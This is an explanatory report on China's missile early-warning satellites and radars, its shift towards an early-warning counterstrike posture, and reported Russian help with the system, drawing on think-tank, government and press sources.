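# Chinese writing on AI for missile early warning and the early-warning counterstrike posture

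## What missile warning does and why China wants it

Missile early warning is the detection of a ballistic missile early enough in its flight for a government to act before the warhead lands. The United States and the Soviet Union built early-warning systems during the Cold War, using satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust and large radars that track warheads through space. China is now building its own. The U.S. Department of Defense judges in its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an early-warning counterstrike (预警反击) capability, which would let it launch its own missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the first enemy warheads detonate. Chinese military engineers publish papers on using machine learning to combine data from different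 sensors into a single judgement. Richter and Tom (2026) survey that work in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group.

The early-warning counterstrike posture is a change for China, which for most of its nuclear history planned to absorb a nuclear strike and retaliate afterward. That plan requires very little warning.

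### What sensors can detect during a missile's flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is under power for a few minutes and coasts for the rest of its flight. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight into three phases, using North Korean missiles aimed at the United States as its example. In that example, the 11,000-kilometre flight to Boston takes about 40 minutes. An American ICBM aimed at northern China would have a broadly comparable flight, and a missile launched from a submarine closer to China would arrive sooner.

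During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, a missile's engines produce a bright plume that infrared satellites can detect within a minute of launch. The panel puts the burn time of North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 at 289 seconds and that of the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 at only about 170, so a satellite has much less time to observe a solid-fuel missile. Once the engines stop, a satellite designed to find plumes has little left to detect. By then it can report that something large took off, roughly from where, and in which direction.

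The midcourse phase comes next and lasts 20 to 30 minutes. The warhead coasts above the atmosphere along with the spent final stage, bits of insulation and any decoys. Large radars do most of their tracking in this phase. They can follow objects thousands of kilometres away, but only once the objects rise above the radar's horizon. The warhead is about a metre long, and a metal-coated balloon can travel beside it on the same path because there is no air to slow lighter objects. Identifying the real warhead is the hardest part of shooting it down. Warning is easier because a government first wants to know whether an attack is under way, but decoys and debris can still make it hard to tell whether ten objects on a radar are ten warheads or only one.

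The terminal phase starts when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, about 100 kilometres up, and lasts less than a minute, which is too short to decide on a response. A leader who means to launch before impact therefore has to rely on evidence from the boost and midcourse phases. Checking the report, reaching the leadership, making the decision and getting missiles out of their silos must all happen within the attacking missiles' half-hour flight.

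The best public account of how a warning centre handles such reports is American. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction divides the work into detection (finding a launch against a background of aurora, solar glare and interference), discrimination (deciding whether the launch threatens US interests) and notification (getting the result to command centres). Operators can adjust the system's sensitivity, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", according to the instruction. Raising the sensitivity lowers the risk of missing a real attack but produces more false alarms.

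American commanders strike that balance differently depending on the kind of attack. For short-range missiles in a war zone, they accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because a mistake there mostly means that troops take shelter unnecessarily. For warning of a nuclear attack on the homeland, the instruction allows "little room for error".

### Launching early, and believing the alarm

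Suppose an attacker fires missiles at noon and the first warheads will land on Chinese silos at 12:30. If China launches its missiles from those silos at 12:20, it is carrying out an early-warning counterstrike. The U.S. Department of Defense describes this as similar to launch on warning, the general English term for any country firing after its sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads land.

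Writers use the term "launch under attack" less consistently. *China May Be Changing Its Nuclear Strategy* (Zhao 2025) uses it for a rapid counterstrike based on early-warning data, which makes it nearly a synonym for launch on warning. Other writers reserve it for a response to a confirmed attack. In their usage, firing at 12:05 on a satellite alert alone would be launch on warning, while firing at 12:20, with the warheads on radar, would be launch under attack. Authors often choose between the two terms simply out of habit.

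China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". This no-first-use pledge would, for example, rule out a nuclear reply if an enemy sank a Chinese aircraft carrier with conventional torpedoes. But *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the Federation of American Scientists' regular survey of the arsenal (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), reports that Chinese officials have in the past privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if someone attacked China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The pledge also doesn't specify whether an enemy has used nuclear weapons first when it launches them or only when they explode. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington considers launch on warning potentially consistent with the pledge. A launch on a false alarm would break it, even if China believed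 it was under attack.

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one track or one judgement about a target. For example, a satellite detects a plume, a radar detects an object on a ballistic path some minutes later, and software identifies both as the same missile and predicts its impact point. Richter and Tom explain that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if one fails. But if the software shows only a fused result, such as a 97 per cent probability of attack, the operator cannot tell which sensor detected what.

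Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors working on different physical principles must each confirm an attack. In American practice, these are infrared satellites and radars. If the satellites report a hundred launches but the radars covering the route detect nothing, the attack remains unconfirmed. A second infrared satellite cannot replace the radars, because a glare that fools one infrared sensor may well fool another. Strategic Command still wants two infrared satellites watching the same area from different angles, which Hayes notes helps to locate and identify a missile. The rule gives up some of the speed and convenience of fusing sensor data in exchange for an independent check.

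### A small force that could wait

China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955 and tested its first in 1964, but its leaders never wanted many. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), a history based on Chinese-language sources, quotes Zhou Enlai as saying in 1957 that the force "should not be large". A year later Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. By that reasoning, the size of the arsenal hardly matters as long as a few weapons survive to reach cities. By the 1980s China could strike back at Soviet cities, and it stopped adding weapons at that point. As late as 2019 it had only about 290 warheads, most of them on missiles that could not reach the American mainland.

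The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *China's Nuclear Inventory* (2024) calls this strategy by its usual English name, assured retaliation. Under it, China expects to survive a first nuclear attack and then do the attacker unacceptable damage. China therefore stored its warheads, missiles and launchers separately in peacetime, and for the most part still does. According to Kristensen and colleagues, most of the warheads are in regional depots and a hardened central store in the Qinling mountains. Before a launch, crews had to bring the warheads out of storage and fit them to missiles. The Program on Science and Global Security at Princeton University estimates that this would delay retaliation by hours, or possibly days.

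China had a procedure for shortening launch preparation in a crisis. Analysts describe six alert stages, from day-to-day readiness to a formal launch order from the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Forces would move up the stages as intelligence warranted. Kristensen and colleagues expect that crews would have time to fit the warheads before a nuclear attack, since one would most likely follow weeks of tension or a conventional war.

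The great merit of the arrangement was that a faulty sensor could not start a nuclear war, because the evidence of an attack would be the explosions. China also worked on missile warning, but retaliation did not depend on it. CSIS traces the first efforts to Project 640, an anti-missile programme that began on Mao's orders in 1964, had a large phased-array radar running in Hebei province by 1974, and ended in 1982.

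### Why waiting came to look dangerous

Waiting to retaliate works only if enough of the force survives the first strike. Zhang dates the change in Chinese thinking to the years after 2011, when Beijing came to regard the United States as its main adversary, and finds that Chinese leaders set the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. The arsenal they had inherited was a deterrent against Moscow but nearly irrelevant against Washington, and it now faced American counterforce weapons, which are accurate enough to destroy missiles and launchers in their hiding places. Some of these weapons carry conventional explosives, so an attacker might disarm a small nuclear force without using nuclear weapons. The three missile silo fields that China began building in its northern deserts in 2020 lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which is at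 least consistent with a fear of such an attack.

Missile defence makes the problem worse. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had held American and Russian defences to a low level, and in 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the threat that American defences should meet. China worries that these defences could stop the few missiles it has left after a first strike. For example, if China had 40 missiles that could reach the United States and a first strike destroyed 36, even a poor defence might stop the four it could still launch.

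The American Physical Society panel counts 44 American interceptors and expects commanders to fire four or five at each object they cannot rule out as a warhead, so about ten objects, decoys included, would use up the stock. The panel also finds that nobody has yet shown that any such system works against a realistic ICBM attack. On those numbers the present defences are a modest obstacle, and the Chinese concern makes more sense as a worry about what they might become. The panel likewise says that American deployments give Russia and China a reason to add missiles as a hedge against future breakthroughs.

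Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the older force was so vulnerable. They argue that because its launchers were in tunnels across vast mountain ranges, no adversary could stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles. They may well be right, but that may not have reassured Beijing. In Zhang's account, the standard is a reliable capacity to strike back, and "some" missiles might not be enough to meet it against a growing defence.

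China has responded mostly by expanding its arsenal, to about 620 warheads by 2026, and building some 320 silos in the desert fields. Silos cannot move and are easy to find in commercial satellite pictures, so missiles in silos would benefit most from a few minutes' warning. Warning could also give mobile launchers time to scatter, and the same sensors could one day guide Chinese missile defences. In its 2015 defence white paper, the government promised to improve "strategic early warning" and "rapid reaction", which CSIS links to a long-standing Chinese fear of an undetected nuclear attack.

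In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, Logan and Saunders (2025) write that, besides sensors, the posture requires missiles ready to fire at short notice and a command system that can process the warning, decide and pass on the order within minutes. They find that China has all of these in rudimentary form, though they did not think it had yet adopted the posture.

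### What each kind of source can show

China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, let alone how it decides whether a missile warning is real, so the evidence is fragmentary and very uneven in quality.

The most detailed pieces are engineering papers in Chinese technical journals. They come from institutions such as the Air Force Early Warning Academy, which trains the PLA's radar and warning officers, the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang, and the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology, a state institute that designs radars. Some affiliations have to be traced indirectly. Richter and Tom connect one paper on recognising ballistic missiles to Korla through two PLA unit numbers, 63618 and 63615, which another researcher had already matched to the site. Papers like this show which problems military engineers think are worth solving, what data they expect to have, and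 what methods they have tried. They don't prove that a system has been fielded, because an officer can test a method on simulated missiles and publish the result without any warning centre ever running the code. The absence of a topic from the journals proves even less, since militaries tend to keep matters such as the procedure for confirming an attack secret.

Military textbooks are closer to policy. Foreign analysts most often cite *The Science of Military Strategy*, which has separate versions from the Academy of Military Science (2013) and the National Defense University (2020). Its passages show what a senior military school wants officers to think about, but they are not orders. Because official white papers state the government's position, they reveal little. The November 2025 white paper repeats that China keeps its nuclear forces at the "minimum level" its security requires, but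 no Chinese government has ever defined that level.

Civilian scholars can be more frank, but they offer interpretation. Tong Zhao, in work for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), asks whether Beijing still holds to its old, limited aim of nuclear stability with Washington, given the expansion and the growing interest in launch under attack. Zhang examines much the same buildup and concludes that China is applying its old strategy to a new enemy.

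American government assessments rest on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, values the annual report as a guide to what the Pentagon believes. The 2025 edition is shorter because it concentrates on newer information, so the Pentagon may still hold earlier claims that the report omits. The hedges in these assessments are part of the findings, as in the judgement that China's large radars are "probably" there to support a counterstrike. Kristensen and colleagues warn of a bias towards the worst case, and past forecasts give them some grounds. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have over 460 nuclear weapons by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. They also warn that analysts inside and outside government build on one another's numbers, so a figure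 can look well supported when everyone got it from the same source.

The U.S. Department of Defense says that China has likely loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched satellite images from several companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three silo fields. They conclude that the loading, if it happened, does not show up in commercial images, but they do not conclude that the Pentagon is wrong.

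## The satellites and radars that supply the data

China can hide what its warning satellites are for, but not the satellites themselves, because hobbyists can track them and publish their orbits. Since 2015 it has launched a series of satellites under the name Tongxin Jishu Shiyan (通信技术试验, "communication technology test"), or TJS. The Pentagon spells the first word "Tongxun". Outside analysts think the name covers at least two kinds of military satellite: infrared early-warning satellites, which the Pentagon and others call Huoyan-1, and signals-intelligence satellites, which intercept other countries' radio and radar transmissions.

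China's official announcements don't show which TJS satellites are for early warning and which are for eavesdropping. When China launched one on 11 June 2026, China Military's *China launches new communication technology test satellite* (2026) said it would be used for "multi-band and high-speed communication technology validation tests". China launched another twelve days later, and Xinhua's *China launches new communication technology test satellite* (2026) gave its purpose as communications, broadcasting and data transmission. China has used the first description both for satellites that analysts think provide early warning and for ones they think intercept signals. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the communications label, noting that TJS-3 has repeatedly approached other countries' spacecraft, which a communications test would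 hardly require.

### Sorting the warning satellites from the rest

In *Remote sensing by satellite*, Smid (2023), a retired Dutch air force officer, counts TJS-2, TJS-5 and TJS-6 as missile-warning satellites and TJS-1, TJS-4 and TJS-9 as electronic-intelligence satellites, and leaves TJS-3 and TJS-7 undecided. Darbey (2025), in a brief for an Indian defence institute, gives the same division. The evidence is mostly circumstantial. A Shanghai institute builds the supposed warning satellites, and a Beijing factory builds the others. TJS-1 reportedly unfolded an antenna about 32 metres across, which would suit intercepting signals. The name of the supposed warning satellites, Huoyan ("fire eyes"), suggests infrared sensors.

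Sources disagree about the roles of some TJS satellites. The satellite-tracking site Orbital Focus suggests that TJS-1 may carry warning detectors and that TJS-2 may be for signals intelligence, the reverse of Smid's list. It suggests TJS-5 could be either. Both the site and Clark's *China launches military satellite toward geostationary orbit* (2021) give missile warning as a possible role for TJS-6.

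The orbits favour Smid's account. All these satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same spot as the Earth rotates. A perfect geostationary orbit has no tilt relative to the equator. In the orbital data that Orbital Focus publishes, TJS-2, TJS-5, TJS-6 and TJS-7 all reached their stations with a tilt of 1.00 degree, while TJS-1, TJS-4 and TJS-9 arrived with less than 0.2 degrees. The shared tilt suggests that the first four belong together, which would add TJS-7 to the group. It doesn't prove anything about what the satellites carry, because an infrared telescope doesn't need a one-degree tilt.

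TJS-7 spent its first year at 146.5° east, north of New Guinea. In November 2022 its operators lowered it by about 330 kilometres, let it drift east for about three and a half weeks, and stopped it at 99.5° west, over the Pacific south of Mexico. From there it has a clear view of the silos in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming that hold American Minuteman III missiles. James Acton, a nuclear-policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2023 that TJS-7 was well placed to detect launches from those silos and that TJS-5 and TJS-6 covered the Pacific, where American submarines patrol.

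The Pentagon says that China "probably" expanded the system in 2024 and early 2025 with two more satellites carrying "likely infrared sensor payloads" in geosynchronous orbit, a class that includes geostationary orbit. It doesn't identify the satellites. TJS-12, launched in December 2024, and TJS-14, launched in January 2025, are the best matches by date and orbit. Both arrived in orbits tilted about 2 degrees from the equator, and TJS-12 took the position that TJS-7 had left. The intelligence staff of the US Space Force (2025) describe TJS-12 as a remote-sensing satellite, which is compatible with missile warning. Some public lists classify it as a signals-intelligence satellite, so the match is only an inference.

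| Satellite | Launched | Catalogued position | Beneath it | Case for a warning role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TJS-2 | January 2017 | 66.5° E (2023) | Indian Ocean | Smid yes; Orbital Focus doubtful |
| TJS-5 | January 2020 | 107.5° E (2023) | Western Indonesia | Smid yes; Orbital Focus unsure |
| TJS-6 | February 2021 | 178.6° E (2021) | Central Pacific | Smid yes; Orbital Focus possible |
| TJS-7 | August 2021 | 99.5° W (2022) | Eastern Pacific | Smid undecided; Orbital Focus possible |
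| TJS-12 | December 2024 | 146.5° E (2024) | North of New Guinea | Fits the Pentagon's description |
| TJS-14 | January 2025 | 18.3° E (2025) | Central Africa | Fits the Pentagon's description |

If all six are warning satellites and are still where the table puts them, China can detect a large missile launch almost anywhere outside the polar regions. A geostationary satellite's view reaches about 81 degrees of longitude to either side along the equator, so most of the world is in view of two or more of the six. The American Minuteman silos are an exception. On the public data, China's view of them depends very largely on TJS-7, which would be roughly 34 to 42 degrees above the horizon there. The next nearest satellite, TJS-6, would be at most about 5 degrees above the horizon in Montana, barely above it in Wyoming and just below it in North Dakota.

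China may also have warning satellites in a different kind of orbit. TJS-13, launched in December 2024, follows a Molniya orbit, a long ellipse that takes it almost 39,000 kilometres above the northern hemisphere. It spends hours there on each orbit and passes quickly over the south. The Soviet Union used such orbits for its first warning satellites because they give a good view of North America and the Arctic. Some lists count TJS-13 and two earlier Shiyan-10 satellites as warning satellites, but the evidence is weaker than for the geostationary group.

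Another drawback of TJS-7's position is that the satellite is always below the horizon from China, so its data must travel through a relay satellite or a ground station abroad. The Department of Defense says that China has communications satellites that can pass critical data from remote-sensing satellites to military operations centres, but relaying the data this way adds another link that could fail.

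China launched at least eight more TJS satellites between March and December 2025. The launch database Orbital Radar lists TJS-24 on 26 May 2026 and TJS-25 on 11 June, before the launch of 23 June. Nobody outside China has publicly shown which of these satellites, if any, carry infrared sensors. The rockets are weak evidence that the two June satellites are not for missile warning. China launched all six satellites in the table on the Long March-3B from Xichang, in the inland south-west, but it launched the June satellites from the coastal site at Wenchang on a Long March-5 and a modified Long March-7. Orbital Focus suspects that earlier TJS satellites launched on those rockets were for signals intelligence, though China may have built a larger warning satellite since then.

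### Ninety seconds, reportedly

The only public figures for how fast the system works come from one sentence in the Pentagon's 2025 report, which states that the satellites "can reportedly detect" an ICBM no later than 90 seconds after it takes off, and that a command centre receives the alert within three to four minutes. The Pentagon marks its own judgements in the same passage with "probably" and "likely", whereas "reportedly" means that the figures came from someone else. It doesn't name the source or vouch for the figures.

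The key findings at the top of Erickson's 2025 article *The Pentagon's New China Report* list "90-second ICBM detection, 3-4-minute alert" without the "reportedly" that appears in the body. Readers who stop at the list would take second-hand figures for measured ones. Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, presents the figures as details that the Pentagon's report was the first to make public, so there is no independent account to check them against.

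Detection within 90 seconds of launch is physically plausible, since the American Physical Society panel thought that satellites could detect a plume within a minute. Detection alone is of little use to a commander, however, because the satellite must follow the plume for a while to establish where the missile is heading. If detection took the full 90 seconds, the satellite would have only about 80 seconds left to measure the course of a solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, compared with more than three minutes for a liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15.

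The sentence is also ambiguous about whether the three to four minutes run from launch or from detection. If they run from launch, processing and transmission take up to two and a half minutes after a detection at 90 seconds. If they run from detection, the alert might go out as late as five and a half minutes after launch. Erickson's paraphrase doesn't settle this, and the difference would matter to a leader with half an hour to decide.

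The Pentagon released the 2025 edition on 23 December 2025, so newer figures may be coming soon, but no successor had appeared as of early December 2026. In July 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) still used the 2025 edition.

### The radars

The large radars that take over tracking after burnout are phased arrays, which have a flat face covered with hundreds or thousands of small antennas. A phased array steers its beam by slightly changing the timing of the signal at each antenna, rather than by turning like an ordinary radar dish. It can redirect the beam in a fraction of a second, so one radar can follow many objects at once. Each face is normally fixed and covers only about 120 degrees, so the direction it points determines which attacks it can detect.

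China's first early-warning radar was the Type 7010, built in Hebei as part of Mao's anti-missile programme. Its builders set an array about 40 metres wide and 20 metres high into a mountainside near Xuanhua, north-west of Beijing, facing the Soviet Union. The radar is best known for tracking falling spacecraft, including the American space station Skylab in 1979.

The Department of Defense says only that China has "several" large phased-array radars, which can probably corroborate the satellites' alerts. Analysts have found the sites in commercial satellite pictures and estimated their coverage from the direction their sloping faces point. The main ones are at Huanan in Heilongjiang province, Yiyuan in Shandong, Lin'an in Zhejiang, Hui'an in Fujian and Korla in Xinjiang. The Huanan radar appears to face north-east, over the Russian Far East and the North Pacific. Yiyuan covers Korea and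 Japan, and the Lin'an and Hui'an radars face the western Pacific and the seas around Taiwan. The Korla radar seems to be on a turntable, which is unusual for an array of that size and would suit a test range at least as well as a warning post. Press reports in early 2025 described another radar in Yunnan, near the border with Myanmar, covering the area towards the Indian Ocean.

This arrangement works well for detecting missiles from the east. It looks less suited to detecting the attack that most worries Chinese planners, an American strike on the new silos. A Minuteman flying from Montana to the silo fields in Gansu or eastern Xinjiang would cross the Arctic and come south over Siberia and Mongolia. The radars in Zhejiang and Fujian would be well over a thousand kilometres from its path and facing the wrong way. Korla could cover the approach if its operators had turned it north. China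 may well have radars that analysts haven't found or have misjudged, but judging by the known sites, radar cover is thinnest on the northern approach to the silos.

### How far away a radar can detect a warhead

However powerful a radar is, the curve of the Earth limits its range, because radar beams travel in nearly straight lines. The limit follows from a right-angled triangle. One side runs from the centre of the Earth to the radar, a distance R. The longest side runs from the centre to the warhead, a distance R + h, where h is the warhead's height. The radar beam, just grazing the ground, is the third side. The angle at the Earth's centre therefore has a cosine of R/(R + h), and multiplying that angle (in radians) by R turns it into a distance along the ground:

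ground range = R · arccos(R / (R + h))

For an Earth radius R of 6,371 kilometres and a warhead altitude h of 1,000 kilometres, R/(R + h) is 0.864. The angle at Earth's centre with that cosine is 0.527 radians, which gives a ground range of about 3,360 kilometres. A warhead that covers an average of 5.6 kilometres of ground each second would cross that distance in 600 seconds, so the radar first detects it about ten minutes before it arrives overhead.

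The calculation treats the Earth as a smooth sphere and ignores the slight bending of radar beams in the atmosphere, which lengthens the range a little. It also assumes that the beam is exactly level. A large radar may not search below about 3 degrees because of hills and clutter, and that limit alone cuts the range to about 3,040 kilometres and the warning time by a minute. The fixed height of 1,000 kilometres introduces little error, because a warhead on the most fuel-efficient path for an 11,000-kilometre flight is still a little above that height when it is 3,360 kilometres from its target. The calculation also assumes that the radar faces the right way and can detect an object a metre long at a straight-line distance of some 3,700 kilometres.

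The most important simplification is that the radar is beside the target. Each 1,000 kilometres further forward along the missile's path adds three minutes of warning. China can gain some time against missiles from the Pacific by using coastal radars to protect inland targets. To the north, its territory limits how far forward it can place radars, which is one reason Russian warning data would be useful.

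At 5.6 kilometres a second, an 11,000-kilometre flight takes about 33 minutes. If the satellite alert arrives four minutes after launch and the radar detects the warhead ten minutes before impact, the satellites are the only source for nearly 20 minutes. The Pentagon says that radars can corroborate the satellites, and Richter and Tom agree that by building both types of sensor China can now require two independent confirmations, though in this example the second would come only ten minutes before impact.

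### Attacks that the system would detect late

The same formula explains why lower-flying weapons are so much harder to detect from the ground. The heights below are illustrative.

| Incoming object | Height | Ground range at which it clears the radar's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM warhead in mid-flight | 1,000 km | 3,360 km |
| Warhead on a flattened path | 200 km | 1,580 km |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | 50 km | 800 km |
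| Cruise missile | 50 m | 25 km |

A submarine can exploit this by firing on a flattened path from fairly close in. At the speed used above, a radar would get less than five minutes' warning of a warhead 200 kilometres up. The submarine can also choose the direction of attack. A missile fired from the Indian Ocean at targets in western China would approach from the south or south-west, where China's only known radar cover is the reported array in Yunnan and whatever Korla can contribute. The infrared satellites would probably still detect the launch, since several of them have the Indian Ocean in view, but the missile might be out of radar view for much or all of its flight. A launch from the high Arctic might instead be visible to radar but missed by the satellites, because geostationary satellites view the far north at a very shallow angle and cannot see anything above about 81 degrees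 of latitude.

A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched by a rocket, so satellites can detect the launch. The vehicle then drops into the upper atmosphere and glides. At an altitude of 50 kilometres and a speed of 3 kilometres a second, it would be detectable by a radar for a little over four minutes before arriving. The vehicle can also turn, so the course satellites measured at launch may be little help in predicting its target.

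Cruise missiles and stealth bombers are even harder to detect, because they may escape both kinds of sensor. Richter and Tom point out that these weapons have weak infrared signatures compared with a ballistic missile's plume. Ordinary satellite photographs can't readily fill the gap. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese analyst who acknowledged in 2024 that people could not keep up with the volume of images needed to track stealth aircraft.

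This gap may matter less for an early-warning counterstrike than it seems. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* includes cruise missiles and stealth aircraft in its idea of "strategic early warning". But Richter and Tom find that PLA researchers write about detecting them in order to shoot them down, and conclude that China is unlikely to want this kind of warning as a basis for nuclear launch. That would be sensible, because radar can't show whether a cruise missile's warhead is nuclear or conventional. But an attacker with enough stealthy conventional missiles could then, in principle, hit some of the silos without setting off the alarm that China is building to protect them, though the silo fields' distance from the coast makes this difficult.

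### The radar that the Sun switched off

China also has skywave over-the-horizon radars, which partly fill the low-altitude gap. They send shortwave radio signals up to the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, which reflects the signals down beyond the horizon. The echoes return the same way. The Department of Defense thinks these radars can probably detect ships and aircraft between the first and second island chains, roughly from Japan and Taiwan out to Guam.

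In May 2024 a solar storm disturbed the ionosphere so badly that one of these radars stopped working for a time. *Solar fury blinds China's stealth-detecting radar, inspiring cosmic early warning network*, by Zhang Tong in the *South China Morning Post*, attributes this account to a leading Chinese space scientist. The radar's functions included detecting stealth aircraft and ballistic missiles up to 3,000 kilometres away. The same storm caused shortwave blackouts around the world.

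The storm did not disable a large phased-array radar of the kind at Huanan or Yiyuan, though some retellings might suggest that it blinded China's nuclear warning system. Those radars use higher frequencies, which pass through the ionosphere instead of reflecting off it. The Sun can still disrupt them, and an unexplained loss of radar during a crisis can look very much like the start of an attack. In May 1967 a burst of solar radio noise jammed the American missile-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, and some US officers at first suspected the Soviet Union.

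China's remedy is better forecasting of solar disturbances. The second phase of its Meridian Project, which Zhang Tong describes as just completed, has 31 ground stations and 282 instruments, including lasers and a radio telescope that images the Sun. Its managers plan to link the network with satellites so that it can issue warnings. Forecasts can't keep a skywave radar working when the ionosphere stops reflecting its signals, but operators can use them to identify the Sun as the likely cause.

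## Russia's help with the warning system

On 3 October 2019, Russian president Vladimir Putin announced at the Valdai Club's yearly meeting of foreign-policy experts in Sochi that Russia was helping China to create a missile-attack warning system. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *Russia helping China to create early missile warning system, says Putin* that he called the project "a very serious thing" that would drastically improve China's defences, since only the United States and Russia had such systems.

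The next day the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, declined to say when the system would be ready. According to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Hails Special Relationship With China Amid Missile System Cooperation*, he said Russia had "special relations" with China, which extended to the most sensitive areas of defence.

Dmitry Stefanovich, an arms-control researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, recalled soon after the speech that a Russian general, Evgeny Buzhinsky, had already mentioned the project at a conference that May. China had reportedly asked more than once to study Russia's experience. Dahlgren (2019) noted in *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System*, written for CSIS, that China had several long-range radars but no larger system for warning of an attack on its territory, which would explain its interest.

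### A $60 million contract

The only public figure for the size of the deal comes from the Russian press. *Russia Exports Its Missile Early-Warning Knowhow to China* (Felgenhauer, 2019) cites the business newspaper Vedomosti for at least one signed contract, worth $60 million, to develop software for the future Chinese system. The Russian analyst Andrey Baklitsky, who also relied on Vedomosti, called the contract "fairly modest" in an article translated in MEMRI's *Russian Expert Andrey Baklitsky* (2019).

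Neither analyst names the contractor, which was most likely Vympel. Vympel's chief executive, Sergei Boyev, is also the chief designer of Russia's own warning system. He said on 4 October 2019 that Vympel's specialists were modelling China's future system, but refused to elaborate, according to TASS's *China hopes for success of work with Russia to create warning system* (2019).

Stefanovich thinks the modelling may have involved working out possible designs for the whole system. An engineer would use a computer to simulate attacks from different directions and see how much warning each proposed set of radars and satellites gave. Chinese planners could then find a gap like the one on the northern approach to the silos before choosing a site for a new radar.

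Russia's defence ministry was then suing the rocket maker Energia for about $78 million for failing to deliver on Russia's new warning satellites, and Felgenhauer notes that later reports put the claim at $550 million. The one known Chinese contract was therefore worth less than the damages Russia wanted over part of its own system. But price is a poor measure of know-how, because Russia could share a frank account of decades of Soviet and Russian mistakes with warning systems for very little money.

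TASS's *Russia achieves certain success in helping China* (2020) reports a fuller account that Boyev gave in August 2020. He said Vympel was working on elements of the system under "the contracts signed", in particular on space control (tracking satellites and debris). He thought it was too early to speak of a full-fledged system because the preliminary studies were not complete and the pandemic had slowed the work.

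Two months earlier, DefenseMirror's *Chinese Missile Early Warning System-with Russian Help-May be Nearing Completion* (2020) had reported that a system based on Russian satellites and radars might be almost finished. Boyev's account is more credible because he played down the progress, even though a contractor at an arms fair has good reason to advertise it.

### Which parts Russia could have supplied

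Boyev's few sentences don't cover most of the system, and Russian experts made informed guesses about the rest. The boldest appear in TASS's *China’s new missile warning system to reduce probability of big war*, which quotes two military magazine editors interviewed the day after Putin's speech. Viktor Murakhovsky said that Russia was giving advice, transferring technology and delivering "some equipment". Igor Korotchenko said that the help was with ground radars. Neither gave a source. Trenin (2019), in *How Cozy Is Russia and China’s Military Relationship?*, concluded that China was not buying a complete system and would probably get help building new parts and upgrading old ones.

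| Part of the system | What it does | Evidence of Russian help |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling software | Tests a planned layout of sensors against simulated attacks | Documented: Boyev confirmed the modelling, and the press reported a software contract |
| Space control | Tracks satellites and debris, so that operators don't mistake them for warheads | Documented: Boyev mentioned it in 2020, without details |
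| Ground radars | Track warheads in mid-flight | Inferred by several Russian experts |
| Data-processing centres | Bring the sensors' reports together | Inferred by Trenin |
| Control system with guards against false activation | Passes on a warning and blocks spurious ones | Guessed at by Murakhovsky |
| Satellites | Detect launches | Disputed: Trenin expected help, Murakhovsky thought China would build its own |

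Radars are the most plausible of the undocumented items. By 2019 Russia had six new Voronezh warning radars working and planned two more, so it had a recent design to sell and engineers who had just built it. Stefanovich expected any deliveries would most likely be individual radar parts. A complete Voronezh would be hard to hide from analysts who search commercial satellite images for Chinese radars, but they couldn't detect Russian components or advice from Russian engineers that way.

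Russian help with satellites is much less likely, because Russia was struggling with its own. Felgenhauer counted three of a planned ten satellites in orbit and judged that the space-based part of the Russian system was not working properly. Baklitsky thought three satellites were enough to cover every area from which an attack might come, but still found Russia's advantage in this field "less convincing".

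Baklitsky also believed that China had no early-warning satellites. China had launched TJS-2 almost three years before Putin's announcement, and if that satellite carries infrared sensors, Russian experts underrated the Chinese programme when they guessed how much help it needed.

### A large transfer, a gesture, or some consulting

Carnegie Endowment's *Tacit Alliance* (2019) argues that Russia's help was substantial. It acknowledges that outsiders don't know which elements Russia worked on, but argues that the help must have been large enough to matter politically, and that Russia's leaders revealed it because they no longer thought they could conceal it. It also argues that Russia had little to lose. Because the two countries are neighbours, Moscow would worry mainly about Chinese ground troops and shorter-range missiles in a war with China. A Chinese system for detecting intercontinental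 missiles would therefore make little difference to such a war, though it would matter a good deal to the United States.

The argument about motive is persuasive, but the argument about size is weak. It infers that the project is large because Putin announced it, but presidents also announce small projects. And if a Russian general had already discussed the plan at a conference, Putin revealed little that was secret.

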